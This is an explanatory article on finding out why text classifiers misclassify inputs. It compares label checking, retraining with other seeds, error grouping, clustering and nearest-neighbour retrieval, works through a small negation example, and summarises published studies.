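# How to explain why a text classifier fails: nearest neighbours, reconstruction and probing compared

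## Where a text classifier can go wrong, and what would explain it

A text classifier is a model that assigns one of a fixed set of labels to a text. People use classifiers to sort news articles by topic, work out what a customer wants from an automated assistant, and decide whether a product review is favourable. In *BTZSC*, Aarab (2026) compared 38 of these models on 22 English datasets without giving them any labelled examples to learn from. The best reached a macro F1 of 0.72, where 1 is a perfect score. Training on labelled texts for a single task helps a great deal, but some errors remain, and they are often puzzling. For example, a classifier might label a review that reads "not good at all" as positive, with nothing in the output to show why.

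A modern text classifier turns the text into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and then turns the vector into a label. A person cannot tell from either one why the classifier chose that label, so engineers use indirect methods. They retrieve the training examples nearest to the misclassified text, reconstruct what the model kept of that text, or train small classifiers, called probes, to test whether the vector still carries a chosen property. What these methods could explain depends on where in the process an error can arise.

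### From text to label

Many classifiers still build on BERT, a language model. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *BERT* (2018) uses a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens and begins every text with a special marker that doesn't stand for any word. The model assigns each token a vector and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, 12 of them in the smaller version. In each layer, the vector at each position takes in information from the vectors at all the others, so by the last layer the marker's vector can reflect the whole text.

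A vector that a model computes from a text at a given layer, before the label, is a hidden representation. (For a single token, researchers also call it an activation.) BERT's label comes from the last one at the marker, which has 768 numbers in the smaller version. The final step is the classification head, which Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2019), in *How to Fine-Tune BERT for Text Classification?*, write as

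p(c | h) = softmax(Wh)

where h is the hidden representation and W is a table of weights with one row for each label c. Multiplying h by W gives one score per label, and softmax rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The classifier outputs the most probable label. For this to work, someone has to fine-tune the model, which means adjusting W and all of BERT's own weights together on texts with known labels. Note that h is then no neutral summary of the text. Training has shaped it to serve these labels, and it may have dropped whatever they did not need.

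In language models like those behind chat assistants, each token draws only on the tokens before it, so a summary of the whole text has to come from the end. *Fine-Tuning Causal LLMs for Text Classification* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2025) compares two ways of getting a label from such a model, using patent documents. One puts a linear head on the vector at the last token, much as with BERT. The other places the text in a prompt and trains the model to produce a word or short code for the right label. The best models of each kind did about equally well, with no statistically significant difference on either of two datasets.

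Prompting also works without any further training. A program compares the probabilities that the model gives to the permitted answers and picks the most probable one, which is how Aarab scored prompted models. The model's output layer, which scores every token in the vocabulary, takes the place of a separate head, and only the scores of the answer words count. The wording of the prompt is then a source of error that a fine-tuned BERT does not have. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked open language models whether short German chat messages came from a human or an AI. OLMo 2 answered "AI" for 89% of the messages when the prompt named the two options in one order, and for none of them in the other order.

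### An example with two numbers

Real hidden representations are too large to follow by hand, so this example uses a classifier whose word vectors have two coordinates, sentiment and negation. The word "good" has the vector (1, 0), "bad" has (−1, 0), "not" has (0, 1), and every other word has (0, 0). The hidden representation is the sum of the word vectors. Since there are only two labels, the head uses a single score, the first coordinate of the hidden representation, and a score above 0 means positive. There are five training texts, A to E, and one test text.

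| | Text | Hidden representation | Score | Classifier's label | True label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | good plot | (1, 0) | 1 | positive | positive |
| B | good, good fun | (2, 0) | 2 | positive | positive |
| C | bad plot | (−1, 0) | −1 | negative | negative |
| D | not bad | (−1, 1) | −1 | negative | positive |
| E | bad, bad acting | (−2, 0) | −2 | negative | negative |
| Test | not good at all | (1, 1) | 1 | positive | negative |

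The last row shows the error to explain. The classifier labels a complaint positive because the score leaves out the second coordinate. It also makes the opposite error on D, one of its own training texts.

### Five causes of an error

Sometimes the classifier is right and the gold label, the one recorded in the dataset as correct, is wrong. In *Explaining the Hardest Errors of Contextual Embedding Based Classifiers*, de Andrade, Cunha and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned BERT on reviews and collected the texts that five classifiers built on it all got wrong. Human evaluators then examined 60 of these texts from each dataset. They attributed 33% of the errors on Amazon product reviews to a wrong gold label, and 16.7% and 6.7% of those on two sets of film reviews. One Amazon review labelled positive complained of a rope that "completely broke off after a couple of months". These shares probably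 overstate the problem for errors in general, because five good classifiers are likely to all disagree with a wrong label. Still, it makes sense to reread the text before looking for a reason inside the model.

If the label is right, the information that decides it may have been lost before the layer under examination. The simplest case is truncation, which happens before the model processes the text. BERT accepts at most 512 tokens, so longer texts must be cut. Sun and colleagues found that 12.69% of the reviews in IMDb, a standard set of film reviews, exceed this limit, as do 46.23% of the articles in a Chinese news set. On average, the choice of what to cut makes little difference: the error rate on IMDb was 5.63% when they kept only the beginning of each review, and 5.42% when they kept some of the beginning and more of the end. But if the verdict in a particular review was in the part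 that was cut, studying the review's vector cannot recover it.

The model itself can also lose information. The two-coordinate classifier adds up its word vectors, which discards their order. "Not bad, good" and "bad, not good" both become (0, 1), so no head could give them different labels. In a real network, the information available to the head depends on the layer, because information moves between word positions from one layer to the next. When Sun and colleagues fine-tuned BERT using the features of its first layer, the error rate on IMDb was 11.07%, about twice the rate for the last layer. Presumably, much of the information needed to predict the label is still spread across individual word positions in the first layer.

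The test text "not good at all" is a different case, because its second coordinate encodes the negation but the head gives that coordinate no weight. Laubrock found something similar in real models that judged whether statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" were true. Probes on the hidden representation separated true statements from false ones without error, but the answers of two models that had not yet gone through assistant training were much worse. Laubrock measured the answers by d′, which is 0 at chance, negative when the two classes come out in reverse order, and at most 4.54 on this set. OLMo 2 scored 0.80 and Apertus, another open model, scored −0.88. After fine-tuning on example conversations, they scored 3.36 and 4.54, while the probes stayed at their maximum.

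A probe that Laubrock trained on plain statements gives a hint about what the earlier answers followed. It put negated statements in the wrong order, as though it detected only whether the city and the country belong together. The toy classifier made nearly the same mistake when it counted "good" and left out "not". However, Laubrock did not test item by item whether the earlier answers followed this pattern.

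It is hard to measure how often a model contains the right answer but does not use it. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a trained probe could pick out the correct answer in 27 to 31% of language models' failures. A control probe with randomized labels did so in 10 to 15%, so some of the first figure reflects the probe's training. Different methods for reading out the answer also agreed only partly on which failures had a readable one.

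*Separating Decision-Rule Misalignment from Readout-Coverage Limitations in Speech Language Models* (2026) offers a way to find out how far the unused information got in models that choose among four emotions in recorded speech. If a small classifier trained on the four answer scores does better than taking the highest score, the scores contained the answer and the rule for choosing was at fault. If a classifier trained on the whole hidden representation does better still, some of the information never reached the scores. The toy error is of this second kind, since "good plot" and "not good at all" both score exactly 1.

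An error can also come from a spurious cue, a feature that correlates with a label in the training data but does not determine the true label. Suppose an engineer notices that D is wrong and refits the head on the five training texts. Weights of 1 for sentiment and 2 for negation classify all five correctly, with scores of 1, 2, −1, 1 and −2. But the only training text that contains "not" is positive, so the new head treats negation as praise and gives "not good at all" a score of 3, which is a worse error than before. Cues also reverse in this way in real data. Laubrock trained probes to tell AI-written from human-written newspaper text, then applied them to chat messages. There the probes tended to score human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, with d′ around −0.5.

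The refit went wrong partly because the training data contain nothing like "not good". A lack of similar cases can cause errors by itself, and it is a plausible cause wherever language is inventive. De Andrade and colleagues looked more closely at 16 errors from one of the film datasets, all on texts that had seemed to contain clear enough cues. Idioms and newly coined expressions accounted for about 38% of them. Such an expression may occur in only one or two documents, too few for a model to learn it properly.

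In the toy example, though, more data would not be enough. The test text's vector equals A plus D minus C, so any linear head gives it the score of A plus that of D minus that of C. If the head labels those three correctly, the test text's score is always above 0, so the head labels it positive. A head that multiplies coordinates can label all six texts correctly, for example with the score s(1 − 2n), where s is sentiment and n is negation. But the five training texts alone give no reason to prefer this head to the linear refit, because both fit them perfectly. Fixing the error therefore requires both a head that can represent how sentiment and negation interact and a training text that shows this interaction.

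Meek (2016), in *A Characterization of Prediction Errors*, used this kind of reasoning to prove that every prediction error is one of four types. The first step in identifying the type is to add the misclassified text to the training set with its correct label and train again. If the new classifier gets everything right, the original mistake was a boundary error, meaning that the data lacked the case. Otherwise, either the training set contains a wrong label (a mislabeling error), the training procedure failed to find a classifier of the permitted kind that fits the data (a learner error), or no such classifier exists (a representation error). With a linear head, the mistake on the test text is a representation error. D looks like the same mistake but is a learner error, since the weights 1 and 2 would have fitted it.

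Meek's types do not map one to one onto the five causes. A representation error can mean that the information has been lost or that the head cannot combine what is there, and spurious cues have no type of their own. Meek's more practical result may be that no program can in general tell a mislabeling error from a representation error. If two texts have different labels and the model has no feature that separates them, either one label is wrong or a feature is missing, and a person has to read the texts to decide.

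### What counts as an explanation

The granularity of an explanation is the size of the unit it uses. For the test text, the unit could be a whole training example that resembles it, a single word ("good"), a feature the model computes, or a named property such as "contains a negation". A whole example is concrete but leaves the reader to guess which of its properties mattered. A single word is more specific but cannot show that "not" should have reversed "good". *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) makes a related distinction between explanations of single neurons and explanations of a whole layer.

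An explanation can be convincing without being true. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes what determined the model's output, from plausibility, the degree to which it convinces a human reader. For example, it is plausible that the toy classifier treated "at all" as a sign of enthusiasm, but this is false, because both words have the vector (0, 0).

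Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a worse case, in which a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its output. They conclude that neither human opinion nor gold labels should decide whether an explanation is faithful. The warning about gold labels matters especially for errors, because a faithful explanation of an error has to describe reasoning that no sensible annotator would endorse. Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to lose some information, so they prefer to ask how faithful it is, and for which inputs. There is still no settled way to measure faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers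 rely on proxy tests whose results can vary between tasks and models.

Explanations also differ in scope. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (Saha, Majumdar and Mitra, 2022) calls an explanation local if it concerns the model's decision on one input and global if it concerns the model's overall behaviour. People who repair classifiers often want something in between that explains a class of errors. For example, "The score came entirely from 'good'" explains one error, while "The classifier ignores negation" applies to many texts and correctly predicts that "not bad" will fail too. A single error can suggest a general claim like this, but a larger sample is needed to support it.

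A nearest-neighbour search finds the training texts that the model represents most like the misclassified one. Reconstruction shows what information about the text remains in the model's hidden representation. Probing tests whether a property named in advance, such as negation, is still present in that representation.

These questions all differ slightly from asking why the classifier chose a particular label. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that a description can hold enough information to rebuild an activation and still be wrong about what the activation does. Lee and colleagues raise a similar worry about probes, which may pick up a correlation that the model never uses. To find out what the head used, we have to intervene by changing the training data, the text or the hidden representation, then see whether the prediction changes.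 In the toy case, setting the negation coordinate of (1, 1) to zero leaves the score at 1, while setting the sentiment coordinate to zero lowers it to 0 and turns the label negative.

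## Collecting the errors and checking the labels

Errors worth explaining come from held-out data, meaning texts the classifier did not see in training. A fine-tuned model can memorise its training texts, so the few it still gets wrong may not resemble the mistakes it will make in use. A nearest-neighbour search is also uninformative for a training text, because the nearest training example is the text itself, as with D in the toy classifier. When labelled texts are scarce, cross-validation makes it possible to collect held-out errors from all of them. De Andrade and colleagues divided each dataset into five parts and trained five times, each time holding out a different part for testing. A model that has not been fine-tuned can be tested on any labelled text. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Gupta, Giri and Talur (2026) collected a prompted model's errors on the training split and kept the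 test split for checking their repairs.

### Checking the gold labels

Even a low rate of wrong labels can account for many of the apparent errors. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, on average, 3.4% of labels were wrong in the test sets of ten popular benchmarks. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 texts would have 34 wrong labels. A classifier with a measured accuracy of 94% would have 60 apparent errors on it. If the classifier gave the true label in all 34 cases, more than half of its apparent errors would be labelling mistakes.

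Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, checked the labels in four datasets about whether a text agrees with its source. An ensemble of four language models relabelled 160 examples from each dataset. Where the ensemble disagreed with the original label, two experts judged the example without seeing either answer. The original label was wrong in 6.2% to 21.2% of the examples, depending on the dataset. Every disagreement would otherwise have counted as a model error, but the label was wrong in 28% to 62% of them. With corrected labels, one fine-tuned model fell from second to eighth place among nine models. The experts did not recheck examples where the ensemble and the label agreed, so some wrong labels probably remain, and the correction may favour models that resemble the ensemble.

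The model's most confident errors are a sensible place to start checking labels. When the ensemble predicted a different label with more than 95% confidence, the original label was wrong over two-thirds of the time.

Skipping the label check can make a classifier worse. Suppose an engineer asks why a classifier called the Amazon review of the broken rope negative, when its gold label is mistakenly positive. A neighbour search might return other complaints about broken products, and a probe might detect negative sentiment. Both results would be accurate, but the engineer could conclude that the classifier gives too much weight to "broke", and then weaken a cue that works.

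Some texts also have more than one defensible label. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) asked four annotators whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and had them give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the annotators judged all the reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them. A label counted as an error if nobody who had chosen it still accepted their own reason. Of 878 distinct labels on 500 sentence pairs, 129 were errors by this test, yet the rest averaged 1.5 per pair. The pairs came from a collection known for disagreement, so ordinary data should have less of it. Still, *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a similar pattern in replications of 14 political science papers, where language models and people disagreed mostly on texts that people also disagreed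 about among themselves. For these texts, the labelling instructions may be what needs fixing.

### Retraining with other random seeds

If the label is right, the error may still be due to chance in one training run. A random seed is a number that fixes the random parts of training, such as the starting weights of the head and the order of the training texts. In *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning*, Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, with five seeds on each of 13 tasks. They reported how often two runs agreed and how often both were right. On a task with two labels, subtracting the second figure from the first gives how often both were wrong.

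On QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, two runs agreed on 96.84% of the examples and were both right on 92.95%, so both were wrong on 3.89%. Since the average error rate was 5.47%, about 71% of one run's errors recurred in another. The same calculation gives roughly 80% for SST-2, a set of film reviews, but only 40% for COPA, where the model picks the likelier cause or effect of an event.

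Explaining an individual error is a waste of time if the whole run failed, as some do. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), ten runs of RoBERTa had an average accuracy of 0.697 on one dataset, with a standard deviation of 0.139. On another dataset, one of the ten runs identified no positive examples correctly.

A practical approach is to train the classifier several times and count how many runs get each text wrong. For example, refitting the head of the toy classifier fixed one of its two mistakes, "not bad", but not the other, "not good at all". The second mistake is stable, so it is a better candidate for an explanation based on the data or the kind of model.

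A stable error can still occur in only one kind of model. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) measures the overlap between two models' errors by dividing the number of texts both got wrong by the number at least one got wrong. On one dataset, this overlap averaged 0.52 among chat-style language models, while RoBERTa produced a different set of predictions. *LR-Robot* (2026) attributes errors shared by five models to ambiguity in the abstracts they were classifying. That is plausible, but wrong gold labels would also produce shared errors, which is another reason to check the labels first.

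### The errors that no classifier avoided

De Andrade and colleagues chose five classifiers that work in different ways, so that a shared error would not depend on any one of them. One was BERT's own classification head. The other four were a nearest-neighbour classifier, a random forest, a support vector machine and a logistic regression, all of which took BERT's vectors as input. The researchers drafted their categories on two small batches of the shared errors, then drew a fresh sample for four evaluators, two from computer science and two from linguistics. The evaluators read each text and said whether the model or the human labeller was at fault, and why.

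| | Amazon products | PangMovie | VaderMovie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts that all five got wrong | 216 | 120 | 85 |
| Model at fault | 50% | 65% | almost 80% |
| Human labeller at fault | 33% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| Model wrong despite clear cues | 25% | 26.7% | 36.7% |

The first row counts texts, and the others give shares of the 60 texts sampled from each dataset. The last row comes from the separate question about reasons, where the other options were sarcasm, ambivalence (praise and complaint in balance), a lack of cues, a wrong gold label and "none of the above". Ambivalence was the main reason in the product reviews, at 30% according to the results, although the introduction gives 40%. Sarcasm was almost absent from the product reviews but accounted for more than 23% of cases in the film reviews.

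The evaluators then sorted the 52 texts with clear cues by linguistic phenomenon. Comparisons and contrasts made up over half of the Amazon cases, and negation, the toy classifier's weakness, was another major cause. In VaderMovie, a third of the cases required knowledge of the world, such as who a director is. These shares are rough because each dataset contributed only 14 to 22 texts.

The taxonomy also calls for caution. All five classifiers used vectors from the same fine-tuned BERT, so their agreement may reflect a fault in the vectors more than a difficult text. Evaluators could choose only one reason, even though reasons overlap. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) shows how much this overlap can matter when classifying language models' reasoning failures. More than one category applied to 50.1% of the failures, and swapping the order of two tests changed the most common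 category for eleven of twelve models.

I think the bigger gap is that the evaluators did not read any reviews that the classifiers got right. If sarcasm were just as common in those reviews, it would not explain the errors.

### Adding a similar text that the classifier gets right

It helps to pair each error with a control, a similar text that the classifier labels correctly. For "not good at all", one control is "not fun at all". Its vector is (0, 1) and its score is 0, so the toy classifier correctly labels it negative. An explanation based only on "not" or "at all" fits both texts, so it cannot explain why only one is misclassified. "Good plot" is a second control, because it contains "good" and is also classified correctly. Together, the controls suggest that the combination of "not" and "good" causes the error.

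A control should have the same gold label as the misclassified text where possible and differ from it in few other ways. If an explanation method gives the same result for both texts, it has probably described their topic or style rather than the error. *ProbeLLM* (2026) applies a related idea to groups of failures. It prompts a language model to describe a group and includes contrasting pairs from the group's edge in the prompt.

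### One text or a recurring group

The question of why a classifier failed may concern a single decision, such as one that someone has complained about, or a whole class of errors. *Do It Right! A Methodology for Successful NLP System Development* (2026) calls errors systematic if they share a common cause, and random if they have no single root cause. Systematic errors are better to target for repair because one fix can resolve many cases.

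Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, give two measures for deciding whether a group matters:

coverage = errors in the group / all errors

error ratio = errors in the group / correct predictions in the group

Suppose a classifier makes 100 errors on 1,000 reviews. The word "film" occurs in 800 reviews, 80 of them errors, so its coverage is 0.8. But its error ratio is 80/720, or 0.11, the same as for the whole dataset, so the word doesn't help explain the errors. "Not good" occurs in 60 reviews, 30 of them errors. Its coverage is only 0.3, but its error ratio is 1, about nine times the overall figure.

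The simplest way to group the errors is by label. Gupta and colleagues counted the errors for each pair of true and predicted labels, and kept the smallest set of pairs that covered at least 75% of the errors. This works well with hundreds of similar labels. With two labels, it only separates false positives from false negatives, so the groups have to come from the texts.

### Finding word patterns with Premise

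Premise is an algorithm that searches for combinations of words that separate errors from correct predictions. *Label-Descriptive Patterns and Their Application to Characterizing Classification Errors* (Hedderich, Fischer and colleagues, 2021) illustrates it with five questions about pictures. "How" and "many" occur together only in questions that the model gets wrong, while "ducks" occurs both in questions it gets right and in questions it gets wrong. Premise should therefore report the combination of "how" and "many" but not "ducks".

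It chooses between patterns by the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation is the one that gives the shortest exact description of the data, counting the length of the explanation itself. Stating which k of n texts contain a word takes log₂ C(n, k) bits, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k texts from n.

Suppose that "not" and "good" occur together in 20 of 100 errors, and that neither word occurs in any other error or in 100 correct predictions. Recording separately which of the 200 texts contain each word takes 2 × 90.4 = 180.8 bits. The description assumes that the reader already knows which predictions were errors, so a pattern for the pair only has to identify 20 of the 100 errors, which takes log₂ C(100, 20) = 68.9 bits. This saves 112 bits, well above the tens of bits needed to state the pattern itself with a vocabulary of 1,000 words. If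 "film" occurs in 10 errors and 10 correct predictions, recording it separately for each group saves only 2.4 bits, so it is not worth including.

Compression alone can also favour patterns that have nothing to do with the errors. If "special" and "effects" occurred together in 10 errors and 10 correct predictions, for example, treating them as a pair would save 93 bits. Premise therefore also applies Fisher's exact test to check whether a pattern's frequency differs between errors and correct predictions by more than chance would explain. The search starts from single words and adds, extends or merges patterns until no change shortens the description further. A pattern can include alternatives, such as "what" with any one of "color", "colors" or "colour".

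Hedderich and colleagues tried Premise on two tasks close to text classification. For a model that answers questions about pictures, it found patterns involving counting, colours and positions. For a model that marks names in text, it found 190 patterns when the model was applied to a new dataset. Fine-tuning this model on five training sentences sampled for each of the top 50 patterns raised its F1 score from 0.61 to 0.67, while fine-tuning on randomly chosen sentences raised it to 0.62.

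This is good evidence that the patterns are useful for repair, but not that each one reveals a weakness in the model. Some reflected different labelling conventions in the new dataset. Others, with words such as "God", "Jesus" and "Samuel", led to Bible passages that nobody had labelled. Someone who hadn't checked the labels could easily have concluded that the model could not recognise biblical names.

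### Clustering the errors

Searching for word patterns misses errors that share a meaning but no vocabulary. Clustering can group these texts by the distance between their vectors. K-means, a common method, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each text to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its texts' vectors, and repeats the last two steps.

The clusters depend heavily on which vectors are used. Otey, Biester and Wilson (2025), in *Representing and Clustering Errors in Offensive Language Detection*, clustered 196 English errors and 106 Arabic ones. With vectors from the classifier's last layer, the clusters mostly grouped errors by predicted label, and 96.59% of the English errors had the same predicted label as the majority of their cluster. People who saw four texts from one cluster and one from another picked the odd one out 27.8% of the time, compared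 with 20% by guessing. With vectors from Sentence-BERT, a separate model trained to represent sentence meaning, they succeeded 67.6% of the time in English but 12.5% in Arabic.

The English clusters from Sentence-BERT mainly grouped texts by the group of people they targeted. This makes the clusters easy to interpret, but the vectors come from a separate model, so they cannot show how the classifier processed the texts. A cluster of errors about religion might also appear only because the test set contains many texts about religion, so its error ratio needs checking.

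Newer methods often ask a language model to describe the errors, as DISCERN does for clusters. Stringham and colleagues tested several such methods on language models' answers to maths and exam questions, where they already knew which topics caused errors. Showing a language model all the errors recovered these topics better than a clustering method in five of seven comparisons. Adding correct answers for contrast made the results worse in six of seven. This counts somewhat against my advice about controls, but the score measured only the recovery of known topics and did not penalise false patterns, which controls are meant to catch.

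People can also guide the grouping. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained a small classifier to recognise members of a group, using a person's judgements of the examples it classified with least confidence. After 250 judgements, out of 12,504 available, it identified online comments in a group called "disagree" with 85.8% accuracy. Groups with telltale words, such as comments about women or Christians, were generally easier to identify than groups based on readers' reactions. The dataset already defined all of these groups, so the experiment does not show how well the method finds a group that nobody has thought of.

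## Finding the training examples nearest to an error

A nearest neighbour is a training example whose hidden representation is closest to that of the text being classified. When a classifier gets a text wrong, its neighbours can suggest where the wrong label came from. For example, they may be mislabelled themselves, or share a word that happens to go with the wrong label in the training data. The search takes little compute, but it needs a training set, so it suits fine-tuned classifiers better than prompted models. A training text can also be close to an error without having contributed to it, so a neighbour is only a possible cause until it has been tested.

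### The search, step by step

Rajani, Krause and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations*, set out a full procedure for classifiers built on BERT and RoBERTa. The classifier processes every training text once, and a program stores each hidden representation hᵢ with its gold label yᵢ. The program then normalises the vectors, so that coordinates with a wide spread do not dominate the distances:

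h̃ = (h − μ) / (σ + ε)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate over the training texts, and ε is a small number that keeps the division stable. The misclassified text's vector, h′, goes through the same step. Next comes the squared distance from this text to each training text:

dᵢ = ‖h̃′ − h̃ᵢ‖²

The k training texts with the smallest distances form the set K. A softmax over the negative distances gives each of them a weight:

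wᵢ = exp(−dᵢ / T) / Σ exp(−dⱼ / T), summing over all j in K

The temperature T controls how quickly the weights fall with distance. At a low temperature, the nearest text gets almost all the weight. A label's share of the vote is the sum of the weights of the neighbours with that label.

The toy classifier's error, "not good at all", has the vector (1, 1). Without normalisation, its squared distances are 1 to A ("good plot"), 2 to B ("good, good fun"), 4 to D ("not bad"), 5 to C and 10 to E. With k = 3 and T = 1, the weights of A, B and D are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. All three have a positive gold label, so the vote repeats the classifier's mistake. The neighbours are a fair hint at the cause, since the training data contain praise with "good" and praise with "not" but no complaint that combines them.

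If we add a sixth training text, F ("not good", labelled negative), and leave the head unchanged, the vote becomes negative, which is correct. F has the same vector as the test text, so its distance is 0 and its weight is 0.67, against 0.24 for A and 0.09 for B. But the head still gives the test text a score of 1 and labels it positive. Retraining would not fully fix a linear head either, because no linear head can label A, C, D and F all correctly. Even the closest possible neighbour therefore doesn't explain why the head labelled the text positive, but it does show that the vector held enough information for the right answer.

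### Distance, layer and number of neighbours

Normalisation is routine, but it can change the explanation. In the five original training texts, sentiment has a standard deviation of 1.47 and negation only 0.4, so normalising magnifies differences in negation. The squared distances become 1.9 for D, 6.3 for A and 6.7 for B, and D gets 98% of the weight. An engineer who normalises therefore sees "not bad" first and suspects negation, whereas one who doesn't sees "good plot" first and suspects the word "good". A distance that weighted the features as the classifier's head does would ignore negation.

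Other measures of similarity give different answers. B is the closest text by dot product, because its vector points the same way as A's but is longer. Cosine similarity compares only directions, so it ranks A and B equally. An explanation of an error that changes with the measure probably needs more evidence before anyone acts on it.

Rajani and colleagues got their best results with the last layer's vector for BERT's opening [CLS] token, which is also the input to the classification head. They tuned k, the number of neighbours, on validation data and used 16 for a training set of 1,666 sentence pairs and 64 for one of about 163,000. A vote can easily include 64 texts, but few people would read that many to understand one error, and the paper's examples show four.

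The vote also depends on the temperature T. With F in the toy training set, raising T above about 2.1 turns the vote positive again, because A and B together then outweigh F. A plain majority vote among the three would also be positive. The neighbours are the same in each case, so it makes sense to read their texts before trusting the vote.

### Searching among texts with the wrong label

Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023), in *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, used nearest neighbours to explain errors by a BERT classifier that detects toxic comments on Wikipedia. They sampled 200 errors and found 28 surprising because they could not see a reason for the prediction in the text alone. For each of these, they looked for a reason in the five nearest training comments whose gold label matched the classifier's wrong prediction. For example,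 the classifier had labelled "dogs pee more than they poo" toxic, and its neighbours included insults and threats containing "pee".

The choice of vector made a large difference. They found a reason for only 6 of the 28 errors with BERT's last-layer vector at the opening marker, for 9 with the average of the text's word vectors, and for 22 with a vector that has one position for each token in the vocabulary. This last vector records how sensitive the prediction is to each of the text's five most important tokens and is zero everywhere else, so two comments are close if the same few tokens mattered in both.

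This seems to contradict Rajani and colleagues' preference for the last-layer vector, but they chose it because it gave the most accurate vote. Fine-tuning probably draws together texts that get the same label, whatever their wording, which helps the vote but makes the neighbours harder to interpret. Similarly, Otey and colleagues found that their clusters of last-layer vectors mostly followed the predicted label.

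A simpler method found a reason for almost as many errors, 20 compared with 22. Ebert and colleagues weighted each word by how strongly it is associated with the predicted label in the data, which uses almost nothing from inside the model. They add that the difference may not be significant, and that what counts as surprising, or as a good reason, is subjective. Vectors made of separate tokens also discard word order, as the toy classifier does.

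A more objective test used film reviews that state their verdict as a rating, such as "3 out of 10". Of 2,500 reviews that BERT labelled negative, 245 contained one. When Ebert and colleagues clustered the reviews by their important tokens, 98% of the reviews in the purest cluster had a rating, and that cluster contained half of all the reviews with ratings. When they clustered the last-layer vectors instead, 12% of the reviews in the purest cluster had a rating, barely more than the 10% in the whole sample.

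Searching only the training texts with the wrongly predicted label helps find those that might have caused the error. But the neighbours then all have that label, so their vote is uninformative, and the search cannot find counterexamples. In the toy case, it would never return F, the only training text that contradicts the prediction. A second search among texts with the correct label can find such counterexamples. If it finds a close match, the training data did contain the relevant case, and the error probably comes from the head or the training procedure.

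### What the neighbours revealed about sentence pairs

Rajani and colleagues worked on the same task as *VariErr NLI*, labelling sentence pairs as entailment (the second sentence follows from the first), contradiction or neutral. They trained BERT on the 1,666 pairs mentioned above, a small part of the standard dataset SNLI. In one pair that BERT got wrong, the first sentence described a man in a white and an orange shirt jumping into the air. The second sentence, "A man's feet are not touching the ground", follows from this, but BERT predicted a contradiction. The four nearest training pairs were all contradictions that mentioned purple and black, which suggested that BERT had linked colour words to contradiction.

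All four pairs also describe someone's clothes, so the researchers could not tell from the neighbours alone whether colours or clothing mattered. To check, they used LIME, which perturbs a text and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions. LIME gave high weights to the colour words.

They then trained BERT on 8,330 pairs, including versions that people had edited slightly to change the label. Researchers use this method, called counterfactual augmentation, to stop models from relying on spurious cues. BERT now classified the pair about the jumping man correctly, but it made new errors. It predicted a contradiction for a neutral pair whose second sentence ended "while the other is not". The four nearest training pairs all contained "not", and three were contradictions. The fourth was obviously mislabelled. It was marked as an entailment, although its first sentence described people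 looking through microscopes and its second was "Multiple humans are not looking under microscopes".

LIME again supported the suspicion, giving "not" the highest weight. More convincingly, BERT's accuracy on entailment pairs with a negation was 10% lower after augmented training than before. This is a good example of how to use neighbours to find a possible cue from a single error, then check it with a word-level method and test its effect on accuracy across a whole group of texts.

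Neighbours can also expose wrong labels in the training set. Rajani and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 10% of the 1,666 pairs, trained BERT and found the single nearest training pair for each validation pair. If the neighbour's label differed from BERT's prediction, they marked the neighbour as suspect. This method had a precision of 0.84 and a recall of 0.73, averaged over three random seeds, so a person who reread about 145 suspects would find roughly 122 of the 167 wrong labels. To reach the same recall by rereading the pairs with the highest training loss first, that person would need to check about 65% of the data, or nearly 1,100 pairs. Real labelling mistakes may be harder to find than these random ones, because annotators tend to make them on difficult texts.

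To test whether neighbours matter for training, the researchers counted how often the search retrieved each pair, removed the tenth retrieved most often and retrained BERT. Its accuracy fell by 4.6%, compared with 1.2% when they removed a random tenth. When they removed 30%, accuracy fell by another 6%, compared with 4% for random removal.

Rajani and colleagues' experiment supports a weaker claim than their conclusion that predictions are closely tied to their neighbours. They measured overall accuracy, and pairs that come up in many searches may simply be typical ones that any classifier needs. They did not test whether removing the neighbours of a particular error would correct it.

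### From whole examples to words

A neighbour is a whole example. *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning* (2020) points out that people are unlikely to accept a similar case as an explanation if they cannot see why it counts as similar. Even experts can fail to spot the shared feature. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts*, Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) read the training tweets that seemed most responsible for a toxicity classifier's errors and noticed nothing odd. When they highlighted the important words inside those tweets, "!" and "you" stood out. Hiding an exclamation mark changed the label of 7.6% of the tweets that had one, compared with 1.8% for a random token.

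One version of training-feature attribution retrieves the training texts nearest to an error and those furthest from it, then trains a small classifier to tell the two groups apart by their words. The words with the highest weights may be what the nearest texts have in common. On film reviews that contained a numerical rating, the top five words included a number 99% of the time, compared with 78% for the best method that looked only at the review being classified. In a small user study, people also identified planted cues far more often when shown highlighted words than when shown whole examples.

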